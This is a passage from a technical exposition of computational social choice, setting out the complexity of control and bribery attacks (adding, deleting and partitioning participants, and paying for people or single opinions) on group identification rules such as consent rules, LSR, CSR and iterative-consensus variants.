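2. For each triple x, y, z, create two more people: a, who stands in for x, and b, who stands in for y. Let z qualify b, and let b qualify a.
3. For each stand-in, create a link. The link and the stand-in qualify each other, and so do the link and the person for the item that the stand-in represents.
4. Add no other qualifications. The targets are all the links and, from each triple, the stand-in a.

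If a link is in the same part as their stand-in or item, the two keep each other in through both rounds. The attacker therefore has to put the stand-in and the item together in one part and the link in the other. This leaves the links without other supporters, so they all drop out in the first round.

Suppose the attacker has done this but x, y and z are all in one part. Then a and b are in that part too. In the first round, z's support keeps b in and b's support keeps a in. In the final round, b's support keeps a in again, so the attack fails.

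When the three items are not all in one part, a and b may be in different parts, in which case a drops out at once. If a and b are together and z is in the other part, b drops out in the first round and a has no other supporter in the final round. The attacker therefore succeeds exactly if the items can be divided as required.

A successful split in this construction leaves the group empty, so the construction also proves that emptying the group by partitioning is NP-complete under f^(2,1), a case of exact control that Junker lists as open. For destructive partitioning with s ≥ 3, the table gives the result that Erdélyi and colleagues report.

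### Attackers who want some people in and others out

Under Junker's convention, an attacker with a mixed goal starts with at least one person to bring in and at least one to exclude, so a rule that prevents either kind of change is immune to the attack. For adding, deleting and partitioning, one kind of change is impossible when s = 1 and the other when t = 1. A rule is therefore immune to mixed attacks by all three methods if either quota is 1.

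Under f^(1,3), an attacker who deletes individuals only to get others into the group can succeed, though finding the right deletions is NP-hard. If the attacker must also get a current member out (mixed control), the attack is impossible. When neither quota is 1, *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* lists mixed control by deletion as solvable in polynomial time for f^(2,2) and NP-complete for all the other rules.

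Exact goals mostly follow the same pattern. In exact control by adding, the attacker specifies the status of every original participant but not of the people they add. If the attacker wants some original participants in the group and others out, the rule is immune when either quota is 1. If they want all of them in, it is immune when s = 1, and if they want all of them out, it is immune when t = 1. Junker shows that the remaining cases are NP-complete.

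Every rule with s = 1 is immune to exact control by partitioning. If t = 1 and s ≥ 2, the rule is immune whenever the attacker wants at least one person in. If both quotas are at least 2, the problem is NP-complete in general, although the attacker cannot get everyone in under any consent rule. Exact control by deleting has no standard version, because everyone is a target and the attacker is not allowed to delete anyone.

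### Quotas that grow with the group

All these immunity results assume that s and t stay the same when the number of participants changes, but many organizations state their thresholds as fractions. Suppose that t = 1 and that s is a majority of the participants. Someone who qualifies themselves and has three supporters among five participants is selected. If two opponents join, the quota rises to four of seven. The person still has three supporters but is no longer selected, so the rule is not immune to destructive control by adding participants.

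Consent rules lose the other two immunities if t grows with the number of people. For example, let s = 1 and let t be a majority. Among five people, a and b disqualify a, while c, d and e qualify a. The quota for excluding a is three disqualifications, so a is in. If the attacker deletes d and e, who both qualify a, three people remain and the quota falls to two, so a is excluded.

Partitioning works too. If the attacker puts a and b in a part by themselves, the quota there is two, and a drops out in the first round. All three attacks change the quota but not the count that decides the target's status, which is three supporters when people are added and two opponents in the other two cases.

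The liberal rule keeps its immunities because neither of its quotas grows. Any other consent rule can keep the immunities it has by stating its quotas as numbers rather than percentages, but a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the group as the group grows. Three supporters are a majority of five people but under 1% of five hundred. A society that wants its threshold to represent about the same share has to adjust it from time to time, and an attacker who can bring about an adjustment regains the power that fixed quotas took away.

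### When the attacker may delete targets

An attacker who wants to keep someone off a committee may not care whether the others reject that person or never consider them. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* therefore studies relaxed deletion, in which the attacker may delete anyone except the people they want in the group. A destructive attack succeeds if none of the remaining targets is in the group.

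No useful rule can be immune to this. If a rule ever admits anyone, the attacker can succeed in a case where that person is the only target, by deleting them. But rules still differ in how hard it is to find an attack within the budget:

| Quota | Attacker may not delete targets | Attacker may delete targets |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | Immune | Polynomial |
| s = 2 | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| s ≥ 3 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

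The value of t makes no difference to these results. When s = 1, the attacker has to delete every target who qualifies themselves, since nothing else can stop them from being socially qualified. The attacker also has to delete every target who disqualifies themselves but has fewer than t opponents. Each deletion may leave another target with fewer than t opponents, and the attacker then has to delete that target too.

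Suppose that under f^(1,2), three targets, a, b and c, all disqualify themselves. Also, a disqualifies b, b disqualifies c, and there are no other disqualifications among these three or from anyone else against them. At first, only a is in. Deleting a leaves only b disqualifying b, which brings b in, and deleting b brings c in the same way. The attacker needs three deletions even though only one target was in at the start. Each deletion is forced, so an algorithm can find them all in a number of steps proportional to n².

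When s = 2, an attacker who may delete targets has to choose which ones to delete. Suppose that targets a, b and c each qualify themselves, and that a and b qualify each other, as do b and c. The attacker cannot succeed without deleting a target. Deleting b is enough, but deleting only a leaves b and c qualifying each other.

With many targets, the attacker has to delete at least one member of every pair of mutual supporters. This is the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a given number of points in a network can include at least one end of every connection. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so the relaxed problem is NP-hard when s = 2. A longer version of the argument covers higher values of s.

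Relaxed deletion changes nothing for an attacker who only wants people in, because they want nobody out. For an attacker with a mixed goal, every rule with t = 1, including the liberal rule, remains immune because deleting people still cannot bring anyone in. But f^(1,t) loses its immunity when t ≥ 2, and the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time for t = 2 and NP-complete for t ≥ 3. For f^(2,2), the problem goes from solvable in polynomial time to NP-complete.

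The relaxation also makes exact control by deletion possible, because the attacker can delete the people they want excluded. Under f^(1,2), this problem can be solved in polynomial time. Under the liberal rule, an attacker who wants at least one person in the group cannot succeed. An attacker who wants the group empty only has to delete everyone who qualifies themselves.

### What the immune rules give up

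In a consent rule, s = 1 means that anyone who claims membership gets it, and t = 1 means that anyone who declines membership stays out. If the quotas are fixed and the attacker may not delete the targets, destructive control by deletion or partitioning is impossible exactly when s = 1. Destructive control by adding people is impossible exactly when t = 1.

How much this matters depends on the group. Under f^(1,5), other people's opinions affect only those who disqualify themselves. A group based on how people see themselves may lose little, but a hiring committee would have to accept every colleague who thought themselves suitable, however many others disagreed. The rule f^(5,1) lets colleagues reject such people and is still immune to destructive adding. But an attacker can exclude a member who has exactly five supporters, including themselves, by keeping one of the other four away.

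Members with more support are harder to exclude by deleting people, although the rule is not immune to this attack. Under f^(5,1), an attacker has to delete 36 people to exclude a member with 40 supporters. More support gives no such protection against partitioning.

The liberal rule avoids all of these attacks by ignoring what people think of one another. In a society of fifty, the profile contains 2,500 opinions, and only the fifty that people hold about themselves affect the result. An attacker who can pay people to change those opinions can still influence the result.

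## Destructive control of rules that build the group in steps

The liberal-start-respecting rule (LSR) is immune to destructive control by adding people, but an attacker can exclude members by deleting or partitioning the participants. The consensus-start-respecting rule (CSR) is susceptible to all three attacks. Proving these results takes more than counting a target's supporters and opponents, which was enough for consent rules, because membership can depend on a chain of approvals.

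### The qualification graph

The profile can be drawn as what Junker calls the qualification graph, with a point for each person and an arrow from a to b whenever a qualifies b. People who qualify themselves have a loop, an arrow from their point back to itself.

Under both LSR and CSR, the group consists of a set of starters and everyone who can be reached from them by following arrows. Under LSR, the starters are the people with loops. Under CSR, they are the people who receive arrows from all participants, themselves included. In the four-person profile used earlier, for example, the chain from a1 to a3 to a4 brings in a4 under both rules.

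Adding a person adds a point and its arrows without changing the existing arrows. Deleting a person removes their point and every arrow to or from it. Partitioning removes all the arrows between the two parts for the first round.

### Adding people

Erdélyi and colleagues proved that LSR is immune to destructive control by adding. A target who is in the group either qualifies themselves or is connected by a chain to someone who does, with each person in the chain qualifying the next. Newcomers don't change what the existing participants think of themselves or one another, so the target stays in, whoever the attacker adds.

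The same openness makes it easy to bring people in, because adding one person who qualifies themselves and everyone else puts the whole society in the group.

CSR loses this immunity because newcomers can remove starters. In the four-person profile, a1 is the only starter, and the group is {a1, a3, a4}. If the attacker adds b, who disqualifies everyone, including themselves, nobody has the approval of all five people. The rule then has no starter, so the group is empty, even though the arrows among the original four have not changed.

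The newcomer's other opinions matter too. Suppose instead that everyone qualifies b, and that b qualifies only themselves and a2. Then a1 is no longer a starter, but b is. The rule admits b, then a2, then a1 and a3, whom a2 qualifies, and finally a4. The group grows from three people to five, even though b disqualifies a1 in both cases.

Choosing whom to add is NP-complete under CSR. Erdélyi and colleagues proved this by a reduction from exact cover by three-sets:

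1. Create 3m targets, one for each element. They are the only participants at first, and they all qualify themselves and one another, so all of them are starters.
2. For each triple, put one person in the pool who disqualifies the three targets in it and qualifies the other targets.
3. Let everyone in the pool disqualify themselves and everyone else in the pool.
4. Allow the attacker to add m people.

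People from the pool can never be starters, because they disqualify themselves. The attack fails if any target remains a starter, so the attacker must give every target an opponent. As under consent rules, this requires an exact cover. With such a cover, no starters remain, so the group is empty.

If the attacker stops only some of the targets from being starters, all of them can still end up in the group. Suppose there are six targets and the attacker can add two people. Adding the people for the triples 123 and 456 empties the group. Adding the people for 123 and 124 leaves targets 5 and 6 as starters, and they qualify the other four, so all six stay in.

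The problem is hard even with a single target. To see this, add another original participant, d, as the only target. Let d qualify the other 3m original participants but not d, and let all of them qualify d. Then d is excluded exactly when no starters remain, so the attacker again needs an exact cover. Under a consent rule, by contrast, excluding one target by adding people is easy, since the attacker only has to find enough of the target's opponents in the pool.

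### Deleting people

Under LSR, an attacker who deletes people has to break every chain from a starter to a target. This is impossible if a target qualifies themselves, because the attacker may not delete targets. Otherwise, the task is a minimum separator problem, which means finding the smallest set of points whose removal cuts every path between two given points. Erdélyi and colleagues add an artificial source with arrows to all the starters and merge the targets into one point. The attack can succeed if and only if the smallest separator between the source and the merged point contains no more people than the attacker may delete. Known algorithms find that separator in polynomial time.

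For example, let x and y be the targets in this society of seven:

| Person | Whom they qualify |
|---|---|
| a | a, d |
| b | b, d, e |
| c | c, e |
| d | x |
| e | x, y |
| x | nobody |
| y | nobody |

The starters are a, b and c, and everyone is in the group. Deleting all three starters would exclude x and y, but deleting only d and e also breaks every chain. One deletion is not enough, because the chain from a through d to x and the chain from c through e to y have nobody in common. If a also qualified x directly, the attacker would need three deletions, because deleting a and either c or e would still leave the chain from b through d to x.

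In general, the number of deletions needed equals the largest number of chains from starters to targets that have no one in common except possibly a target. This is Menger's theorem, a standard result about networks.

Under CSR, deleting people can also create starters. If only one person disqualifies b, deleting that person gives b unanimous approval. Erdélyi and colleagues proposed an algorithm that finds a minimum separator. If the separator contains all the starters, the algorithm deletes them and repeats the process with any new starters. Junker's master's thesis, *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification*, showed with a six-person counterexample that this can use too many deletions. The algorithm fails in the same way on the profile below, where the target is a6 and the budget is two.

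| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, a1 is the only starter, so deleting a1 alone cuts every chain. But a2 then becomes a starter, since only a1 disqualified a2, and a6 is still in the group. Deleting a2 makes a3 a starter. The original algorithm deletes all three, exceeds the budget and wrongly reports that no attack exists. The attacker should instead delete a4 and a5, the only people who qualify a6, and leave a1 in place so that a2 and a3 cannot become starters.

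The corrected algorithm considers both options:

1. If a target is a starter, the attack is impossible. Otherwise, find a minimum separator between the starters and the targets. If it exceeds the budget, the attack is impossible.
2. If at least one starter survives the separator, the attack succeeds. Anyone who becomes a starter through the deletions must have the surviving starter's approval, so if the survivor cannot reach a target, neither can they.
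3. If no starter survives, take each starter in turn and find the smallest separator that spares that person. If one of these fits the budget, the attack succeeds.
4. If none does, every successful attack has to delete all the current starters. Delete them and reduce the budget. If nobody has become a starter, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The number of steps grows at most in proportion to n^3.5, so destructive control by deletion is solvable in polynomial time under CSR, as Erdélyi and colleagues had concluded.

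### Partitioning people under LSR

A target who qualifies themselves survives both rounds of any partition under LSR, because they are a starter wherever the attacker puts them. If no target qualifies themselves, the attacker can always succeed by putting all the targets in one part and everyone else in the other. The targets' part then has no starters, so the rule eliminates all of them in the first round, even if they qualify one another.

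Erdélyi and colleagues therefore only need to check whether each target qualifies themselves, which takes a number of steps proportional to n. In the four-person profile, LSR admits everyone, but an attacker can exclude a3 and a4 by putting them in a part of their own, because neither is a starter, even though a3 qualifies a4.

Partitioning can be much more powerful than deletion because the attacker can split the society without a limit like the one on deletions. In the seven-person society, an attacker limited to one deletion cannot exclude x and y, but an attacker who can partition the society can always exclude them. For CSR, the complexity of destructive control by partitioning is unknown.

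### Getting people in

Yang and Dimitrov proved that LSR is also immune to constructive control by deleting and by partitioning. If no chain leads from a starter to a person, removing people or arrows cannot create one.

LSR has all three immunities because nobody already in the group drops out when more people take part. In symbols, if T is a subset of T′, then f(φ,T) is a subset of f(φ,T′). Adding people therefore cannot exclude a member. Deleting people cannot bring anyone in, because anyone in the smaller society's group was already in the larger one's. After a partition, the final round involves a subset of the original participants, so its group cannot contain anyone who was not in the original group.

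Consent rules with t = 1 have the same property, so LSR and the rules f^(s,1) with s ≥ 2 are immune to the same three attacks. CSR lacks the property because a newcomer can remove its starters.

Constructive control by adding is NP-complete for both rules. For LSR, Yang and Dimitrov use 3m targets who qualify nobody and a pool of people who each qualify themselves and three targets. The attacker can add at most m people from the pool, so all the targets get into the group only if the added people's triples form an exact cover. For CSR, they also have everyone qualify everyone in the pool, so that anyone the attacker adds becomes a starter.

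Constructive deletion under CSR is easier. The attacker needs at least one starter, so an algorithm can try each person in turn, delete everyone who disqualifies that person and check whether all the targets are then in the group. It doesn't have to try two starters at once, because any two starters must qualify each other, so either one would bring in the other.

| Attack | LSR, destructive | LSR, constructive | CSR, destructive | CSR, constructive |
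|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding people | Immune | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deleting people | Polynomial | Immune | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Partitioning people | Polynomial | Immune | Unknown | Unknown |

### Getting some people in and others out

Under Junker's convention, LSR is immune to mixed control by all three methods, because each method rules out one of the two changes the attacker needs.

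CSR is immune to mixed control by deletion, in which an attacker tries to bring some people into the group and exclude others, even though an attacker can use deletion to achieve either goal separately. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* gives a short proof. Suppose that the attacker wants to bring in p, who is out, and exclude q, who is in, and that some set of deletions brings in p. After the deletions, a chain must lead to p from some starter r. Since the attacker may not delete q, q still takes part and must qualify r. But q was in the group before the deletions, so r was in it too. The chain from r to p also existed then, so p was already in, which contradicts the assumption.

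This immunity depends on p starting outside the group. If everyone the attacker wants in the group is already there, and the attacker must keep them there while excluding others, attacks can succeed and the problem is NP-complete. In the six-person profile above, for example, an attacker who wants to keep a1 and exclude a6 can delete a4 and a5.

The immunity also disappears under relaxed deletion, where the attacker may delete the people they want out. In the proof, q could then no longer stop r from becoming a starter. Mixed control by relaxed deletion is NP-complete under CSR. The proof uses a reduction from satisfiability, in which each variable becomes a small group of people:

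- Two people stand for the variable being true and being false. Both qualify a person whom the attacker wants in.
- Each of the two also qualifies two people whom the attacker wants out, a different pair for each.
- Each condition in the formula becomes a person whom the attacker wants in, and whom the people standing for the values that satisfy it qualify.

The attacker has three deletions per variable, plus one for an initial starter whose removal brings the rest of the construction into the group. Deleting both people representing a variable's values would exclude the four unwanted people, but also someone the attacker needs. Keeping both would require deleting all four unwanted people. The attacker therefore has to delete one of the two and the two unwanted people whom the other qualifies. The remaining people give each variable a value, and everyone the attacker wants is in the group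 if and only if those values satisfy the formula.

Relaxed deletion changes less when the attacker only wants to exclude people. Under LSR, the attacker still needs a minimum separator, but the separator can include targets. Suppose again that a qualifies x directly in the seven-person society. Excluding x and y took three deletions when the attacker had to spare them, but now takes only two, because the attacker can delete x and y.

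Under CSR, adding an artificial person, w, turns a relaxed problem into an ordinary one. All the original targets qualify w, no one else does, and w is the only target in the new problem. Then w is left out of the group exactly when none of the remaining original targets is in it. In the thesis, w disqualifies everyone, but this would leave CSR without any starters. The reduction works if w instead qualifies everyone except w. Relaxed destructive deletion is therefore solvable in polynomial time under both rules.

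When the attacker specifies everyone's status, relaxed deletion is also solvable in polynomial time under CSR. LSR is immune to relaxed deletion if the attacker wants at least one person in the group. If the attacker wants nobody in the group, deleting everyone who qualifies themselves is enough.

### Requiring members to agree

Under CSR and LSR, one member's approval is enough to add another person. The group is often empty, because there are no starters, or very large. Kasher and Rubinstein suggested a stricter procedure. It also starts with the people whom everyone qualifies, but then adds only people who qualify themselves and whom the existing members agree on.

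Their description leaves two points open. The members who have to agree could be all those admitted so far or only the latest arrivals. And if there are no starters, the group could be empty, or one could argue that nobody among the starters objects to anyone and admit everyone who qualifies themselves. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* turns these possibilities into three rules:

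- The iterative-consensus rule, or IC, begins with the people whom everyone qualifies. In each later round, it admits those who qualify themselves and whom everyone admitted in the previous round qualifies. It stops when a round admits nobody.
- The 2-stage-iterative-consensus rule, or 2IC, has the same starters. It then admits those who qualify themselves and whom all the starters qualify, and stops there.
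- The 2-stage-liberal-iterative-consensus rule, or 2LIC, works like 2IC if there are starters. If there are none, it admits everyone who qualifies themselves.

Under 2IC, a third stage would not change the group. Anyone left out after the second stage either disqualifies themselves or is opposed by one of the starters, and the same reason would exclude them in a third.

In the thesis's six-person example, a1 and a2 are the starters, and everyone except a3 qualifies themselves. Both starters qualify a4, so IC, 2IC and 2LIC all admit a4. The starters do not both qualify a5, but a4 does. IC therefore admits a5 in the next round, when only a4's opinion counts, and its group is {a1, a2, a4, a5}. 2IC and 2LIC leave a5 out, so their group is {a1, a2, a4}. CSR also admits a3, and LSR admits all six people.

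If a1 and a2 disqualified themselves instead, there would be no starters. IC and 2IC would then select nobody, while 2LIC would select a4, a5 and a6. In this way, 2LIC meets the non-emptiness requirement in Kasher and Rubinstein's Liberal Principle.

IC, 2IC and 2LIC are not immune to destructive control by adding people. Suppose that a and b qualify themselves and each other, and that the attacker adds c, whom everyone qualifies and who qualifies everyone except a. The starters are now b and c. All three rules exclude a because c does not qualify a, whereas CSR would keep a because b does.

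Under 2LIC, adding a single person can remove most of the group. A large society may well have no starters, meaning people whom everyone qualifies. 2LIC then gives the same result as the liberal rule, but it does not share that rule's immunity. Suppose that thirty people in a society of fifty qualify themselves and there are no starters, so the group has thirty members. If the attacker adds someone whom everyone qualifies but who disqualifies all fifty, that newcomer is the only starter and blocks everyone else. The group shrinks from thirty people to one, whereas under the liberal rule the original thirty would all stay in.

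Choosing whom to add is NP-complete under all three rules. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing at most k sets from a list that together contain every element. Each element becomes a target who qualifies everyone, and each set becomes a person in the pool who disqualifies exactly the targets in that set. Everyone the attacker adds becomes a starter, and the attack succeeds if and only if at least one added person disqualifies each target.

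The reduction also shows that the problem probably remains hard even when the budget is small. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can solve it within a number of steps equal to a fixed power of n times a factor that depends only on the budget.

An attacker can also exclude someone by deleting a member who supports them. Suppose three people, g, v and x, all qualify themselves. x qualifies everyone, g qualifies everyone except v, and v qualifies everyone except x. At first, g is the only starter and brings in x under all three rules. If the attacker deletes g, nobody disqualifies v, so v becomes the only starter, and x is left out because v does not qualify x.

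Putting g in one part and v and x in the other has the same effect on x in the first round, so the rules are not immune to partitioning either. The thesis proves that destructive deletion is NP-complete for all three rules but does not cover partitioning.

The constructive results differ more between the rules. Adding people is NP-complete for all three, but deleting people is NP-complete only for IC and solvable in polynomial time for 2IC and 2LIC. The thesis found that none of the three rules is immune to any form of control or bribery it considered. It suggests IC for situations where resilience matters, because almost every attack it studied on that rule is NP-complete. However, as the examples with three participants show, NP-completeness offers little protection in a small group, where an attacker can try every option.

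## Bribery, to which no responsive rule is immune

A rule is responsive if, in at least one society, someone's place in the group depends on people's opinions. Every responsive rule is susceptible to bribery. The useful questions about such a rule are how much a successful bribe costs and how hard it is to find the cheapest one.

### Why a large enough budget always works

The argument for destructive bribery has five steps:

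1. The briber can rewrite a bribed person's row of the profile in any way.
2. An immune rule has to withstand every budget, including one that pays for all n people.
3. With that budget, the briber can replace the profile with any other profile of the same people.
4. Suppose that a is in the group under profile φ and out under profile ψ. A briber who faces φ and has a as the only target can buy ψ and succeed.
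5. An immune rule therefore allows no such pair of profiles. In any given society, it must give each person the same status whatever anyone thinks.

The converse also holds, because changing opinions achieves nothing if the outcome doesn't depend on them. The same argument applies to constructive bribery, and to microbribery once the budget reaches n² opinions. It doesn't apply to control, where the participants keep their opinions. For example, LSR is immune to destructive control by adding people because newcomers cannot break a chain of approvals, but a briber can pay someone in the chain to break it.

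One consent rule, with s = 1 and t = n + 1, is immune to destructive bribery, but only because it always admits everyone. People who qualify themselves are in, and so are people who disqualify themselves, because n people cannot supply n + 1 disqualifications. The rule also satisfies Samet and Schmeidler's condition, since s + t = n + 2. If t is fixed, the immunity ends when the society grows to t people. For example, f^(1,5) admits everyone in a society of four, but in a society of five, a briber can exclude someone by paying all five to disqualify them.

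A defender of a responsive rule could dispute the second step, since some people may refuse any bribe. If the briber cannot pay the targets, the liberal rule becomes immune, because only a target's own opinion affects their status. No other consent rule with fixed quotas gains this immunity. If s is at least 2, the briber can exclude a target who has exactly s supporters by paying one of the supporters other than the target. If t is at least 2, the briber can exclude a target who disqualifies themselves and has t − 1 opponents by paying one more person to disqualify them.

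### Paying for people or for opinions

In the four-person profile used earlier, keeping both a1 and a3 out under f^(2,2) requires bribing two people or changing three opinions, because a1's new row can disqualify both targets.

The price of the same goal depends on the rule:

| Rule | People to bribe | Opinions to change |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule | 1 | 1 |
| f^(2,2) | 2 | 3 |
| CSR | 1 | 1 |
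| LSR | 2 | 2 |

Under the liberal rule, a3 is already out, so only a1 has to change their opinion of themselves. Under CSR, a1 is the only starter, and the group becomes empty if any one person stops qualifying a1. Under LSR, both starters, a1 and a2, have to stop qualifying themselves.

Under a consent rule, the two prices are equal when there is a single target, because each person holds only one opinion about that target. They can differ when there are several targets. Consider two societies, each with six people who all qualify themselves. In the first, one person, the hub, qualifies the other five and is qualified by each of them. In the second, the six people form a ring and each qualifies both neighbours. There are no other qualifications. Under f^(2,1), everyone in both societies is in the group.

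In either society, a briber must change six opinions to empty the group, because removing each person takes at least one change, and changing that person's opinion of themselves is enough. In the first society, the briber only has to pay the hub, because the other five then have only their own support. In the ring, the briber has to pay three people, every second one around the circle.

When the briber pays per opinion, each target can be treated separately. Erdélyi and Yang attribute this to the fact that, under a consent rule, a person's status depends only on their own column of the profile, and each microbribe changes one entry in one column. For each target, the briber compares the cost of having them qualify themselves with fewer than s supporters with the cost of having them disqualify themselves with at least t opponents. The briber takes the cheaper option and adds up the costs over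 all targets.

This approach also works for constructive, mixed and exact goals. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) extended it to opinions with different prices, where the briber buys the cheapest opinions sufficient for each target. Microbribery of consent rules is therefore solvable in polynomial time for all these goals.

When the briber pays per person, one bribe can change a whole row and so affect every target. The best person to bribe for one target may be a poor choice for the others.

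### Choosing whom to bribe under a consent rule

Destructive bribery of consent rules is NP-complete whenever s is at least 2. The ring shows where the difficulty comes from. Under f^(2,1), an unbribed person is out only if the briber pays both neighbours, so the briber has to pay at least one person in every neighbouring pair, which is the vertex cover problem.

The following construction turns any vertex cover problem into a bribery problem for a rule f^(s,t) with s ≥ 2:

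1. Create a target for each point in the network. Let each target qualify themselves and the targets to whom the network connects them.
2. Give each target s − 2 private supporters, who qualify that target and nobody else.
3. Add t people who disqualify everyone.
4. Let the briber pay as many people as the vertex cover may contain.

A bribed target can disqualify themselves and has at least t opponents, so they are excluded. An unbribed target whose private supporters are also unbribed has s − 1 supporters, counting themselves but not connected targets. They are excluded only if the briber has paid every target connected to them. Paying a private supporter is never better than paying the target directly. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when the network has a small enough vertex cover.

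Destructive control by deletion, by contrast, is easy when s = 2, because every deletion is forced. A briber may bribe either a target or that target's supporters. The same choice made relaxed deletion NP-complete when s = 2.

In 2017, Erdélyi and colleagues proved that constructive bribery is NP-complete when t is at least 3, using a reduction from exact cover, but the case t = 2 remained open for some time. By the duality between the two goals, destructive bribery with s = 2 remained open as well.

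They had already shown that the problem could be hard only if the budget was larger than s, which is a constant, but too small to pay every target who disqualifies themselves. If the budget is at most s, the briber can try every affordable set of people. If it is larger than s and covers all those targets, the briber can pay them and spend anything left on other people. Everyone the briber pays then qualifies everyone, which gives each target enough support. In the remaining case, the briber has to leave some of those targets unpaid and buy everyone else who disqualifies the unpaid targets.

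Erdélyi and colleagues proved in the 2020 journal version of their paper that this case is hard too, using a reduction from vertex cover that works for all t ≥ 2 and s ≥ 1. Boehmer and colleagues point out that the briber in this reduction wants everyone in the group, so the proof also covers an exact goal. Together with the duality, the proof shows that exact bribery is NP-complete for every consent rule except the liberal rule. Under the liberal rule, the briber just pays each person whose opinion of themselves conflicts with the goal.

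### A constant quota or a quota in the input

The remaining destructive case is s = 1 with t ≥ 2, and published results on it appear to conflict. By duality, it is equivalent to constructive bribery with t = 1 and s ≥ 2. Erdélyi and colleagues gave a proof that the constructive problem is solvable in polynomial time. Junker calls their claim incorrect unless s is a constant, and lists the problem as NP-complete for all s ≥ 2.

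Both results are correct, but they concern different problems. The 2017 paper specifies that the quotas are constants that don't depend on the number of people, so each pair of quotas defines a separate problem. In the hardness proofs, the quota is part of the input, so it can grow with the society.

For the destructive goal with s = 1 and a constant t, the algorithm first bribes every target who qualifies themselves, because they would otherwise be selected. If the budget doesn't cover this, the attack is impossible. Everyone who is bribed disqualifies everyone, so all the targets now disqualify themselves. If the briber can still pay t more people, any t will do, because they give every target t opponents. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every set of people that the remaining budget allows, each with fewer than t members.

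In a society of fifty with t = 3, there are at most 1,276 sets to try. With t = 26, a majority, there can be more than 600 trillion. Junker bounds the algorithm's running time by order n^(t+2), which is polynomial for any constant t but not if t grows with n.

To prove that a growing quota makes the problem hard, Junker uses exact cover by three-sets, restricted so that each of the 3m elements is in exactly three of the 3m triples. The destructive version has a target for each element and another person for each triple. Each target disqualifies all the targets, including themselves. The person for a triple qualifies the three targets in it and disqualifies the others. Each target then has 6m − 3 opponents. With s = 1 and t = 6m − 2, every target is selected, but one more opponent would exclude any of them.

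Bribing a target achieves nothing, because the targets already disqualify one another. Bribing the person who represents a triple gives the three targets in that triple the opponent they lack. With m bribes, the briber can exclude all 3m targets only if the bribed people's triples form an exact cover.

The smallest interesting case has six targets and six other people, so the rule is f^(1,10). The triples can be the same as in the two societies used earlier for control by deletion:

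| Society | Targets whom each of the six other people qualifies | Bribes needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 123, 456, 124, 356, 145, 236 | 2 |
| Second | 124, 235, 346, 145, 256, 136 | 3 |

In the first society, the briber can remove every target by paying the two people whose triples are 123 and 456. In the second, any two triples overlap, so two bribes always leave at least one target in the group. Finding the cheapest bribe is hard in general, even when each target needs only one more disqualification to be removed and only three people can supply it.

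Boehmer and colleagues had earlier proved hardness with a reduction from the independent set problem, which asks for k points in a network with no two of them connected. The destructive version of their construction has, for each connection, a target who needs k − 1 more disqualifications. The two people who represent the connected points already disqualify this target, so bribing either of them adds nothing. With k bribes, the briber can therefore bribe one of the two but not both. Other targets ensure that every bribe goes to someone who represents a point. The quota in this construction is k + 2, so it too grows with the problem.

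Unless P = NP, Junker's phrase "for all s ≥ 2" cannot mean that the problem is hard for each fixed s, because the same survey gives an algorithm that runs in O(n^(s+2)) time. This is polynomial for each fixed s, and is O(n⁴) when s = 2.

### Bribing people under CSR and LSR

Destructive bribery is trivial under CSR. The briber pays any one person to disqualify everyone, which leaves no starters and an empty group.

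Under LSR, the briber must first bribe every target who qualifies themselves. Such a target makes control by deletion impossible but adds at most one bribe here. After that, bribing someone to disqualify everyone has the same effect as deleting them, because no chain of approvals can continue past them. Erdélyi and colleagues therefore use the same polynomial-time minimum separator method as for control by deletion. In the seven-person society used for deletion, bribing d and e excludes x and y.

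Getting people into the group can be just as cheap. Under LSR, one bribe is enough, because the briber can pay anyone to qualify themselves and all the targets. Under CSR, one bribe is enough if there is a starter, who can be paid to qualify everyone. If there is no starter, the briber has to create one by choosing a person and paying everyone who disqualifies them. The people bribed can also qualify all the targets, so the problem is still easy.

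A briber can also get some people in and keep others out, although LSR is immune to all three kinds of control for this goal. Boehmer and colleagues solve the bribery problem in at most order n³ steps for LSR and n⁴ for CSR, even when people have different prices. In their method for LSR, the briber first pays the unwanted people who qualify themselves. The next step is to find the cheapest separator that cuts every chain from the starters or the wanted people to an unwanted person. The briber pays everyone in the separator to qualify themselves and the wanted people, and to disqualify everyone else. If the separator is empty and some wanted people are still out, one more bribe brings them in.

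The chains from the people the briber wants in matter because someone who joins the group can bring others in. In the four-person profile under CSR, suppose the briber wants a2 in and a3 out. Paying a1 to qualify a2 instead of a3 is not enough, because a2 then brings a3 back in. The briber has to pay a2 as well.

### Changing single opinions under CSR and LSR

Boehmer and colleagues showed that destructive microbribery is also solvable in polynomial time under both rules. The briber removes arrows from the qualification graph instead of people, and must find a minimum cut, the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every chain. Under LSR, a starter's approval of themselves counts as the first arrow in a chain. In the seven-person society, excluding x and y takes three changed opinions, one more than the number of people to bribe. For example, the briber can have d disqualify x and e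 disqualify both x and y.

Under CSR, the briber can either give every starter an opponent, which empties the group, or let at least one starter remain and cut every chain from that starter to the targets. The algorithm tries each possible surviving starter and takes the cheapest solution overall.

Under CSR, a briber who pays per person can need far fewer payments than one who pays per opinion. Suppose everyone in a society of 50 qualifies everyone, and the briber wants one person out. Bribing one person is enough, but a briber who pays per opinion needs 49 changes, because all the others have to disqualify the target. Emptying the group would take 50 changes.

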